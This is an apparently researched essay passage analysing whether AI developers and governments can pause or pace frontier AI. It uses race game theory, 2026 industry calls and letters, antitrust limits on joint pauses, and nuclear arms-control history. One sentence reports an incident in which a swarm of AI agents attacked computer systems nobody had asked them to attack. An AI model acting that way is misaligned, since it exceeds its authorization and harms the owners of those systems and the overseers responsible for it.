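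The trust needed in an assurance game also varies widely. In case B, a party should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 6 percent likely to do so. If b drops from 0.4 to 0.3, that threshold rises to about 58 percent.

The two governments may also disagree about the numbers. If one believes it is in case A, it will race. The other, expecting this, will race too, even if it believes it is in case B. A joint pause therefore requires convincing both governments of the danger.

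So far both parties have chosen at the same time. If one party can stop first, and visibly, its rival's best reply in case B is to stop too, and a unilateral pause becomes a mutual one. In case A the rival would keep racing, but it would get 0.752 only while the other side kept pausing. If the other side noticed at once and resumed, the cheat would end up with 0.49, less than the 0.63 it would have had by pausing. Slow discovery would leave the cheat with a head start, so a mutual pause depends heavily on quick detection.

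The example favors pausing alone by assuming that one party's restraint makes everyone safer, lowering the risk from 0.6 to 0.4 in case C. If a single racer were as dangerous as two, the risk would stay at 0.6, and the lone pauser would get 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.328, less than the 0.36 from racing. The argument for pausing alone would then fail, because the party would give up some of its chance of winning without getting any safety in return.

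### More than two parties

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. The model measures rivalry by enmity, e, which is 1 − b in the notation used above.

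Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety gets a slightly better chance of winning, but its AI is slightly more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, each would win only one time in n, so the more teams there are, the less each one loses by being reckless. No team can gain by changing its choice when every team's safety level s is µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

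With µ at 1 and b at 0.4, as in cases A and B, the chance of disaster is 17 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. With b at 0.8, the chance is zero for both, because losing matters too little to the teams to justify taking risks.

What the teams know about each other also matters. With µ at 1 and b at 0.4, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
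|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 72% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for a mutual pause, because governments that inspect each other's laboratories will learn how far along their rivals are. If the agreement then collapses, they may race more recklessly than before. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

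Adding teams can reduce the danger. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. With µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.4 percent with two teams to 2.4 percent with five. This exception is narrow and applies where the risk is already small.

The teams in the model never negotiate, so the model describes the race that an agreement would have to replace. Agreements also become harder as the number of parties grows. If each party independently keeps its word with probability 0.9, a pause between two parties holds 81 percent of the time and a pause among five holds 59 percent of the time.

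### Critics who hear "unilateral"

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from the summer of 2026, concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work." That phrase fits only one of the two proposals the article opposes, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States. The other proposal is a treaty with China modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article argues against it separately, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record.

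The nuclear comparison also makes pausing alone sound more familiar than it is. A country with a large arsenal can scrap part of it as a gesture of goodwill and still deter an attack with the rest. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent of that remaining arsenal, particularly if even a short lead grows over time.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, lost patience with this criticism in 2026. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps answering that a unilateral pause would let China win. Between interruptions, the supporter tries to raise better objections and answer them. China might refuse, but the supporter argues that it has more reason to agree than the United States does because it is behind. It might cheat, but each country could monitor the other's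 data centres. A pause might sacrifice the benefits of AI, but people could keep using existing models, and the two governments could agree in advance on what would start and end the pause.

The supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" As evidence, Alexander quoted the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China signs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to be willing to stop that no country falls behind by stopping. He also quoted David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who would start with a conditional pause agreed among company leaders, then seek one between the United States and China, and then an international one.

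Many readers complained that the opponent was a straw man, though others had heard prominent people argue this way. Some objected that if China is behind, the United States has all the more reason to keep its lead, and that a pause that left chip production alone would let China close the gap. Others expected both governments to agree on weak inspections because each would want to cheat more than it wanted to catch the other cheating. That would be a real danger in case A, but in case B neither side wants to cheat on a pause that is working, and both would want inspections good enough to reassure them.

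Another reader asked whether supporters would pause anyway or keep racing if China refused, and suspected that people who say AI will kill everyone would rather pause anyway. That is true of some of them. The director of PauseAI US thinks a pause by everyone would be ideal, but has also said, as a personal view, that a unilateral pause would be safer than none. In the director's view, foreign laboratories learn a great deal by imitating American frontier research and would take longer to make the same discoveries without it. The director also thinks that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do.

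If followers mostly copy, a pause by the leader slows everyone, and the risk falls as it does in case C. The usual reply is that the followers would still narrow the gap, so the leading countries would reach the most dangerous systems closer together and have less time for safety when they need it most. A country that has already stopped unconditionally also has less to offer in exchange for a rival's restraint. Alexander is right about the main proposals, but he should have answered the question about refusal, because a supporter who would race on after a refusal is proposing a different policy from one who would stop anyway.

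### Spending a lead

A leader may be able to pause alone without losing the race if it stops for less time than its rivals need to catch up. Alexander called this a surgical pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, he wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. The West would use almost all of its lead for safety research and still finish first. In the terms of the example, it would lower p while keeping w almost the same.

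The participants found a surgical pause more attractive than the letter's six-month pause, which Alexander reported that none of them would defend. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. The companies that cared most about safety were also the most likely to comply, so the six-month pause would set them back relative to less careful rivals. A surgical pause would come later, when researchers had more advanced models to study. But the leader would have to know how close it is to danger and how far behind its rivals are, and it may know neither. Supporters suggested estimating both very conservatively.

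How long a laboratory can pause without losing its lead also depends on who else pauses. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a few months at most usually separated the American laboratories from each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeded six to twelve months, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026). One American laboratory alone could therefore stop for a few months at most before another overtook it. All of them together might manage six to twelve months, and a pause that included China would have no such limit.

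If a lone pause lasts longer than the pauser's lead, rivals have reason to doubt that it will continue, because in cases A and B the pauser does better by resuming. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, proposed that governments pause until they had an agency to examine new frontier models. They would also put pressure on rivals by restricting chip exports to countries that neither cooperated nor set up their own regulators. But an opponent's argument about nuclear weapons persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought.

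A pause that leaves out some countries could also do harm. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay Alexander quoted at length from the same debate, predicts that the researchers least worried about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, and that their governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Those countries' progress would then limit how long the pause could last. These predictions carry less weight the further behind the excluded countries are.

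### The calls of 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic described how much of its research its models were already doing and warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". No system existed for checking this, and Anthropic promised to help develop one.

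Anthropic wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The 2023 letter needed no trigger because it called for an immediate pause, but it set only a minimum length of six months. Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

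Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, replied that the leading laboratory could do more by itself. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, he suggested that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That would hold only until another laboratory used the model to build a better one. Howard was pointing out that Anthropic had kept the advantage it was warning about, and he did not want a slowdown himself.

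Others questioned the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed days earlier for a share offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company gives up little by promising to stop if everyone else does while there is no way to meet that condition.

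The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, thought that better verification would not help much. Its members had argued earlier that the advantages of leading in AI give every state and company a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that even if others detected the breach, they could not force a large enough country to comply. They had learned from their own attempt to set up an international body for tracing cyberattacks that getting rival states to commit to a plan is harder than working one out.

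That experience is good evidence about how slowly governments commit. But the argument about incentives assumes something like case A. The group also disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI, so it has little reason to accept the higher risks of case B. Someone who does accept those risks can answer that nobody has to force a large country to comply. If it cheats, the others can resume, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept the agreement. How well that threat works depends on how far ahead the cheating country is by then.

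On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The employees wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reprints the text, thezvi stressed that the signatories were asking for preparation and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

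The 2023 letter had few signatories from inside the leading laboratories. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed this one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count that thezvi reproduced suggests about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The signatures show how some of the most senior researchers saw the risk, but they are weak evidence of what most employees thought.

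Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the companies in case A, the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the signatories' statements sound more like case B. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that survival required coordination because nobody was willing to stop alone. If he is right about the danger, a company that could confirm its rivals had stopped would want to stop too, so verification tools would be very useful. In a true prisoner's dilemma, there would also need to be a penalty for companies that didn't stop.

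Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the employees had understated the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety as much as experts disagree about whether AI will destroy civilisation. His complaint has some merit, but the vaguer text attracted people who would not have signed a stronger warning.

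Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

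Under his plan, Anthropic would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports to China. This order makes sense if b is higher between two American companies than between the United States and China, because a pause is easier to agree on when each side is less afraid of losing.

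Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning. A mutual slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order, which is a reason for outsiders to set the terms but does not weaken the argument about risk.

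### When agreeing is illegal

State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a text hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). But American companies that agree with each other to stop may be breaking the law.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the deal without hearing the justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement.

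Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating help make a mutual pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are evidence of an agreement. A safety defence may not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the defence a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thought judges might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people outside the industry, but doubted that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing that.

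The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. On Felstead's account of the law, the subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed on something, not just that several executives separately favoured the same policy. Even a weak case could discourage the talks that a mutual pause requires.

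Felstead's cleanest remedy is a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei proposed legislation of this general kind on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. Parekh reports that the pacing rules would block companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

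Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. His company had said in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. These positions are compatible only if he thinks China will not agree to pause or nobody could check whether others had.

Anthropic also announced steps that it would take alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using the model for research into greater capabilities. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. A six-week delay gives up a significant part of the company's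 lead when the next laboratory is only a few months behind. But Anthropic was prepared to wait 14 days by itself and wanted a law that would make everyone wait at least four times as long. This is roughly what the example predicts for a party that fears both the danger and its rivals.

Even under that law, restraint would be mutual only among the companies it covers, and China's laboratories could continue. Amodei wanted to tighten export controls at the same time so that America could slow down and keep its lead. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though Stanton (2026) predicted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House would resist it.

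## How nuclear races and pauses went

People on both sides of the AI pause debate make claims about what rivals do when a government holds back. Nuclear history offers several chances to check these claims. Since 1942, governments have repeatedly stopped, slowed or offered to stop some part of nuclear weapons production, whether alone, in step with a rival or under a treaty. It also matters whether a government already had as many weapons as it wanted, because it then gives up much less by stopping.

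### Racing against nobody

Leo Szilárd helped start the American bomb project six years before he petitioned against using the bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilárd had prepared, alerting President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible. Roosevelt approved a large programme in October 1941. Many of the scientists who joined it were refugees who believed they were racing Hitler.

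Germany dropped out of the race to build a nuclear bomb in June 1942. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, tells this story in *Are you really in a race?* as a warning to people who work on AI. The Germans expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. The evidence for this reason is weaker because it comes mainly from the memoirs of the armaments minister, Albert Speer.

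Germany made this decision alone and in secret, before it had any weapons, so the Americans kept racing. Belfield thinks their fear of Germany may have brought the bomb forward by a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 percent of national income on it in a single year. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, he suggests, the world might have had a better chance of controlling it. That is speculation, and a slower start could also have ended with two or three governments building a bomb at about the same time, since physicists in several countries knew by 1939 that one might be possible.

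Belfield's main advice is to make sure you are actually in a race. The Manhattan Project suggests that learning you are not in one may not be enough to stop the work. In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Work at Los Alamos continued, with the United States still at war with Japan and the factories almost ready. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone.

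The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a similar mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. American analysts feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most of the American bomber force in a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recalled official predictions of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. The United States hurried to build its own missiles.

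According to Ellsberg, the Soviet Union turned out to have four missiles in 1961, while the United States had about forty. The official intelligence estimate of September 1961 was higher, at 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but both figures are far below several hundred.

Soviet leaders decided in 1958 against building up their first missiles. They could not expect the United States to show the same restraint, because Nikita Khrushchev was telling the world that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He wanted the United States to think the Soviet Union was strong, and a country that wants to look strong to its rival has a reason to hide its restraint.

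Openness didn't always help either. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and in 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a convention banning them. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating. Belfield describes how the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly in response to an American programme that no longer existed. The convention had no inspections that might have reassured Soviet officials.

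Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, writes in the magazine Asterisk that American analysts in 1949 thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Dario Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China in AI could likewise be too high or too low.

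### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb and had fewer than twenty. That March a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, proposed putting nuclear technology under United Nations control. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, named after the two officials who led the work, an international authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would have spread its plants among many countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have gained a large advantage.

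Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs in later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn early having given up very little.

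Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss enforcement. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union paused during the talks. The Americans exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and the Soviets continued their crash programme. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, one of Baruch's aides, Franklin Lindsay, considered what a one-sided halt to bomb production would achieve. After a frank conversation with a Soviet diplomat, he concluded that it would "in no way induce the Russians" to accept inspection. His conclusion rested on a single conversation, but Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own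 bomb.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The governments distrusted each other, their interests clashed around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The case is therefore weak evidence that such a plan must always fail, but it does show how hard it is to agree on who goes first when only one side has the weapon.

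Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, and governments can observe a rival's nuclear tests more easily than its AI research. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

### The moratorium that broke down

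At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series, and it reserved the option to resume if the United States and Britain continued testing. Both did, and the United States set off 35 explosions in the Pacific between April and August.

The Soviet announcement still put political pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research library that publishes declassified documents. Radioactive fallout had frightened people around the world. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. All three squeezed in more tests before talks began on 31 October.

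The resulting moratorium on testing began as a conditional pause and became mutual. It had no treaty, inspectors or penalties, and it held for almost three years, from November 1958 to September 1961. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

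The negotiators could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit to find out whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb. The Americans at first wanted 20 visits and later considered as few as five, but Khrushchev never offered more than three. The Soviet bluff that had helped create the missile gap also made it harder to agree on a test ban. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

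The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. Khrushchev and President Kennedy had both been under pressure from their militaries to resume. The first Soviet test came one day after the decision was announced, so Soviet scientists must have been preparing while the diplomats were still negotiating. In October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion ever, about fifty megatons. Kennedy resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

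The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in the sixteen months to the end of 1962, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by all three nuclear powers in the six years before the moratorium. Scientists had evidently continued to devise new tests during the moratorium.

The pause had not slowed the production of weapons either. According to figures the American government later declassified, its arsenal grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. The Soviet Union, which broke the moratorium first, had roughly a tenth as many.

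In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only, which would need no inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* records that the Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, rejected the proposal. Khrushchev accepted a similar one in the summer of 1963. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had completed large test series, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how close they could come to war.

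The treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the governments still could not agree on inspections, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). After signing, the Soviet Union withdrew even its offer of two or three inspections a year.

After the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the superpowers never tested in the atmosphere again, which was a gain for public health. They moved their tests underground, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped them continue developing weapons by making underground tests routine. Kennedy had also hoped the treaty would put pressure on China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964.

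### Cutting production by mutual example

Warheads accumulated during the moratorium because the factories kept running. The nuclear powers began slowing production in 1964. In the *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* on 8 January, Johnson (1964) announced that the United States was cutting enriched uranium production by 25 percent and shutting four plutonium reactors. He called on US adversaries to do the same, but said that even without an agreement the country should not "stockpile arms beyond our needs".

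President Johnson proposed a joint announcement to Khrushchev in March 1964 and waited weeks for an answer. On 20 April both governments announced cuts. The new American cuts, spread over four years, would combine with earlier reductions to lower plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records.

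The Soviet commitment was vaguer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. He would not give a figure for uranium because he wanted to take all of NATO's production into account, and he knew nothing of France's plans. He called the approach "mutual example" and accepted that it was not disarmament.

Britain joined in, but the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, told Parliament that it had already reduced its supplies to the minimum it needed and was gradually ending military plutonium production (Hansard, 1964). Asked about the lack of inspections, he replied, "It suits everybody, so nobody will be tempted to break it."

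If he was right, the three countries were in something like case C in the worked example, where each party does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The United States had close to 30,000 warheads by then. Johnson's budget was also meant to save money, and in the same address he had spoken of closing obsolete installations. This is the clearest case of one country cutting first and its rival following without a treaty. But Johnson gave up material he did not need, and nobody checked what the Soviet Union did.

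The British promise turned out to be reversible. Hansard (1970) confirms that Britain had stopped making uranium-235 for weapons in 1963 because it had enough. It stopped making military plutonium too, but Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that Britain had since produced more to meet "a further defence requirement" (Hansard, 1985). Her government insisted that its policy had always been to make the minimum necessary.

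Full halts in production came much later. Russia has not produced weapon-grade uranium since 1989, according to Future Policy's *Nuclear facilities and materials* (2015). In 1995, Britain announced a moratorium on making fissile material for weapons. France announced one in 1996 and decided to dismantle its plants, which makes restarting production slower and more expensive. Each country made its own decision to stop. American presidents since Eisenhower have sought a treaty to end production everywhere, as the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010) recounts, but they have not secured one.

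The countries that stopped producing fissile material for weapons were the ones with large stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) lists India and Pakistan as still producing material for weapons. The Panel also believes that Israel is making plutonium, and considers North Korea able to make both plutonium and enriched uranium. All four have much smaller arsenals than the United States or Russia. France has said it will build new weapons as necessary from the material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

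### Countries that never built the bomb

Most governments chose not to have nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. A study that Kennedy received in February 1963 named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Four eventually did (China, India, Israel and South Africa), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not.

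The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could join and keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022) counts 191 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

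The treaty was weak at first. Robichaud's Asterisk essay compares it to a white picket fence, because it marked a boundary but would not have stopped anyone determined to cross it. After India tested a device in 1974, countries that sold nuclear technology agreed on tighter export rules. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons and offered them protection in return. Sanctions, and occasionally air strikes, made trying to build them riskier. Over time, most governments also came to believe that a respectable country should not have nuclear weapons.

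These countries are the strongest historical evidence for restraint, because they held back before they had any weapons. Some of them could certainly have built a bomb. But many relied on a nuclear-armed ally, so they could forgo their own weapons and still have nuclear protection. South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then given them up, and it did so as the Cold War was ending.

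The Non-Proliferation Treaty did less to restrain the countries that were ahead. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain kept making plutonium for weapons for about two decades after joining. The total number of warheads rose until the late 1980s, though by 2021 it had fallen to about a third of its 1971 level. The 2023 letter, by contrast, asked the leading developers to stop first. A closer AI equivalent of the treaty would let today's leaders keep their most capable models and ask everyone else not to build similar ones.

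| Case | Form of restraint | Stock of weapons at the time | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1942 | Unilateral and secret | None | The United States kept racing |
| Soviet missiles, 1958 | Unilateral and hidden by boasting | Very few missiles | The United States built more |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Proposed agreement, never adopted | Under twenty American bombs, no Soviet ones | Both sides continued |
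| Soviet test halt, March 1958 | Unilateral | Hundreds of Soviet weapons, thousands of American ones | The United States tested, then offered a joint pause |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Reciprocal, without a treaty | As above, and growing | The Soviet Union resumed and the United States followed |
| Test ban, 1963 | Treaty | Thousands on each side | Both kept it and tested underground |
| Production cuts, 1964 | Unilateral, then reciprocal | More than the United States needed | The Soviet Union announced smaller, vaguer cuts |
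| Production halts from the late 1980s | Separate national decisions | Large surpluses | Countries with small arsenals kept producing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Treaty | None in most member countries | Most kept it, and a few built bombs |

Countries with nuclear weapons sustained restraint longest when they had little more to gain from the activity they gave up. An anonymous critic of an AI pause made this point about the arms control deals of the 1970s, arguing that the great powers had simply tired of paying for so many weapons. That explanation fits the 1964 cuts well, but it is too cynical about the test ban, which responded to a real public fear of fallout. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that AI has no obvious plateau, its leading developers may never reach a point where they would lose little by stopping.

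The cases also suggest that rivals do not always exploit restraint. Moscow's test halt in 1958 led to a joint moratorium, and Johnson's cuts led to Soviet ones. In both cases, the country that moved first made its restraint public and gave up something it could easily resume or did not need. No country in the table gave up a decisive lead hoping its rival would do the same.

### Has anyone stopped a powerful technology?

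In a forum debate about pausing AI, the same critic offered to bet up to $1,000 that no very powerful technology that was useful in the short term and either profitable or of military value had been effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim, who had proposed a moratorium on dangerous systems, offered two counterexamples. He conceded that neither was exactly what the critic had in mind, and he thought the bet's terms were too vague to settle.

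His first was CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Companies used them in refrigerators, aerosols and many other products, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them down. This is a good example of the world giving up something useful and profitable. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did much the same job, and no country expected CFCs to help it win a war. A laboratory that cannot train a more capable AI has no equally capable substitute.

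Manheim's other example, human cloning, fits less well. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, and some countries still let scientists clone embryos for research. Many voters found human cloning repugnant, and no large industry or army planned to use cloned people, so most governments gave up very little by forbidding it.

Nuclear proliferation is the best answer in the thread, because it involves a weapon that many governments had seriously considered building. Manheim pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also looked implausible when governments proposed it. The critic replied, correctly, that nobody had kept the most powerful countries from getting the bomb. The critic added that Ukraine had reason to regret giving up the Soviet weapons on its territory, the last of which had gone by 1996. Ukraine never had full control over those weapons, but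 Russia has invaded it since it gave them up, and other governments have probably noticed.

The critic is right about the leading powers but wrong about nearly every other country. Manheim also rejected the premise that advanced AI is useful in the relevant sense. He argued that if nobody knows how to make a system safe, building it is closer to Russian roulette than to acquiring a weapon. The disagreement over precedents therefore depends partly on the disagreement over risk, which past bans cannot settle.

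### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases of restraint other than bans, including many technologies that governments considered and then abandoned or delayed. Edward Teller, for example, had ideas for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nuclear-powered aircraft proved too risky and expensive. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered ended without a bomb.

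Maas argues that people underestimate how often states abandon weapons projects, because weapons that were never built get little attention. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume it could never have worked, even if officials dropped it out of fear or because of a treaty.

The list is useful evidence against the claim that governments build everything they can, but many of the cases are weak precedents for stopping AI. A ten-gigaton bomb would have been of little military use to a country that already had thousands of smaller ones. Other projects ended because of cost or office politics. A reader of Maas's collection objected that electric cars lost out a century ago because of their batteries, not because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, as Maas had suggested.

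Another reader noted that many of the examples involve only one or two countries. If one government abandons a project, another may later take it up. For example, the United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, and Russia has since developed and flown one.

Maas observes that governments found it easier to give up projects that were slow, had a single owner and earned nothing before they were finished. AI companies, by contrast, sell each new model while working on the next, and several of them are competing. Maas does not claim that his cases make a halt to AI likely or even desirable.

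### When a pause becomes permanent

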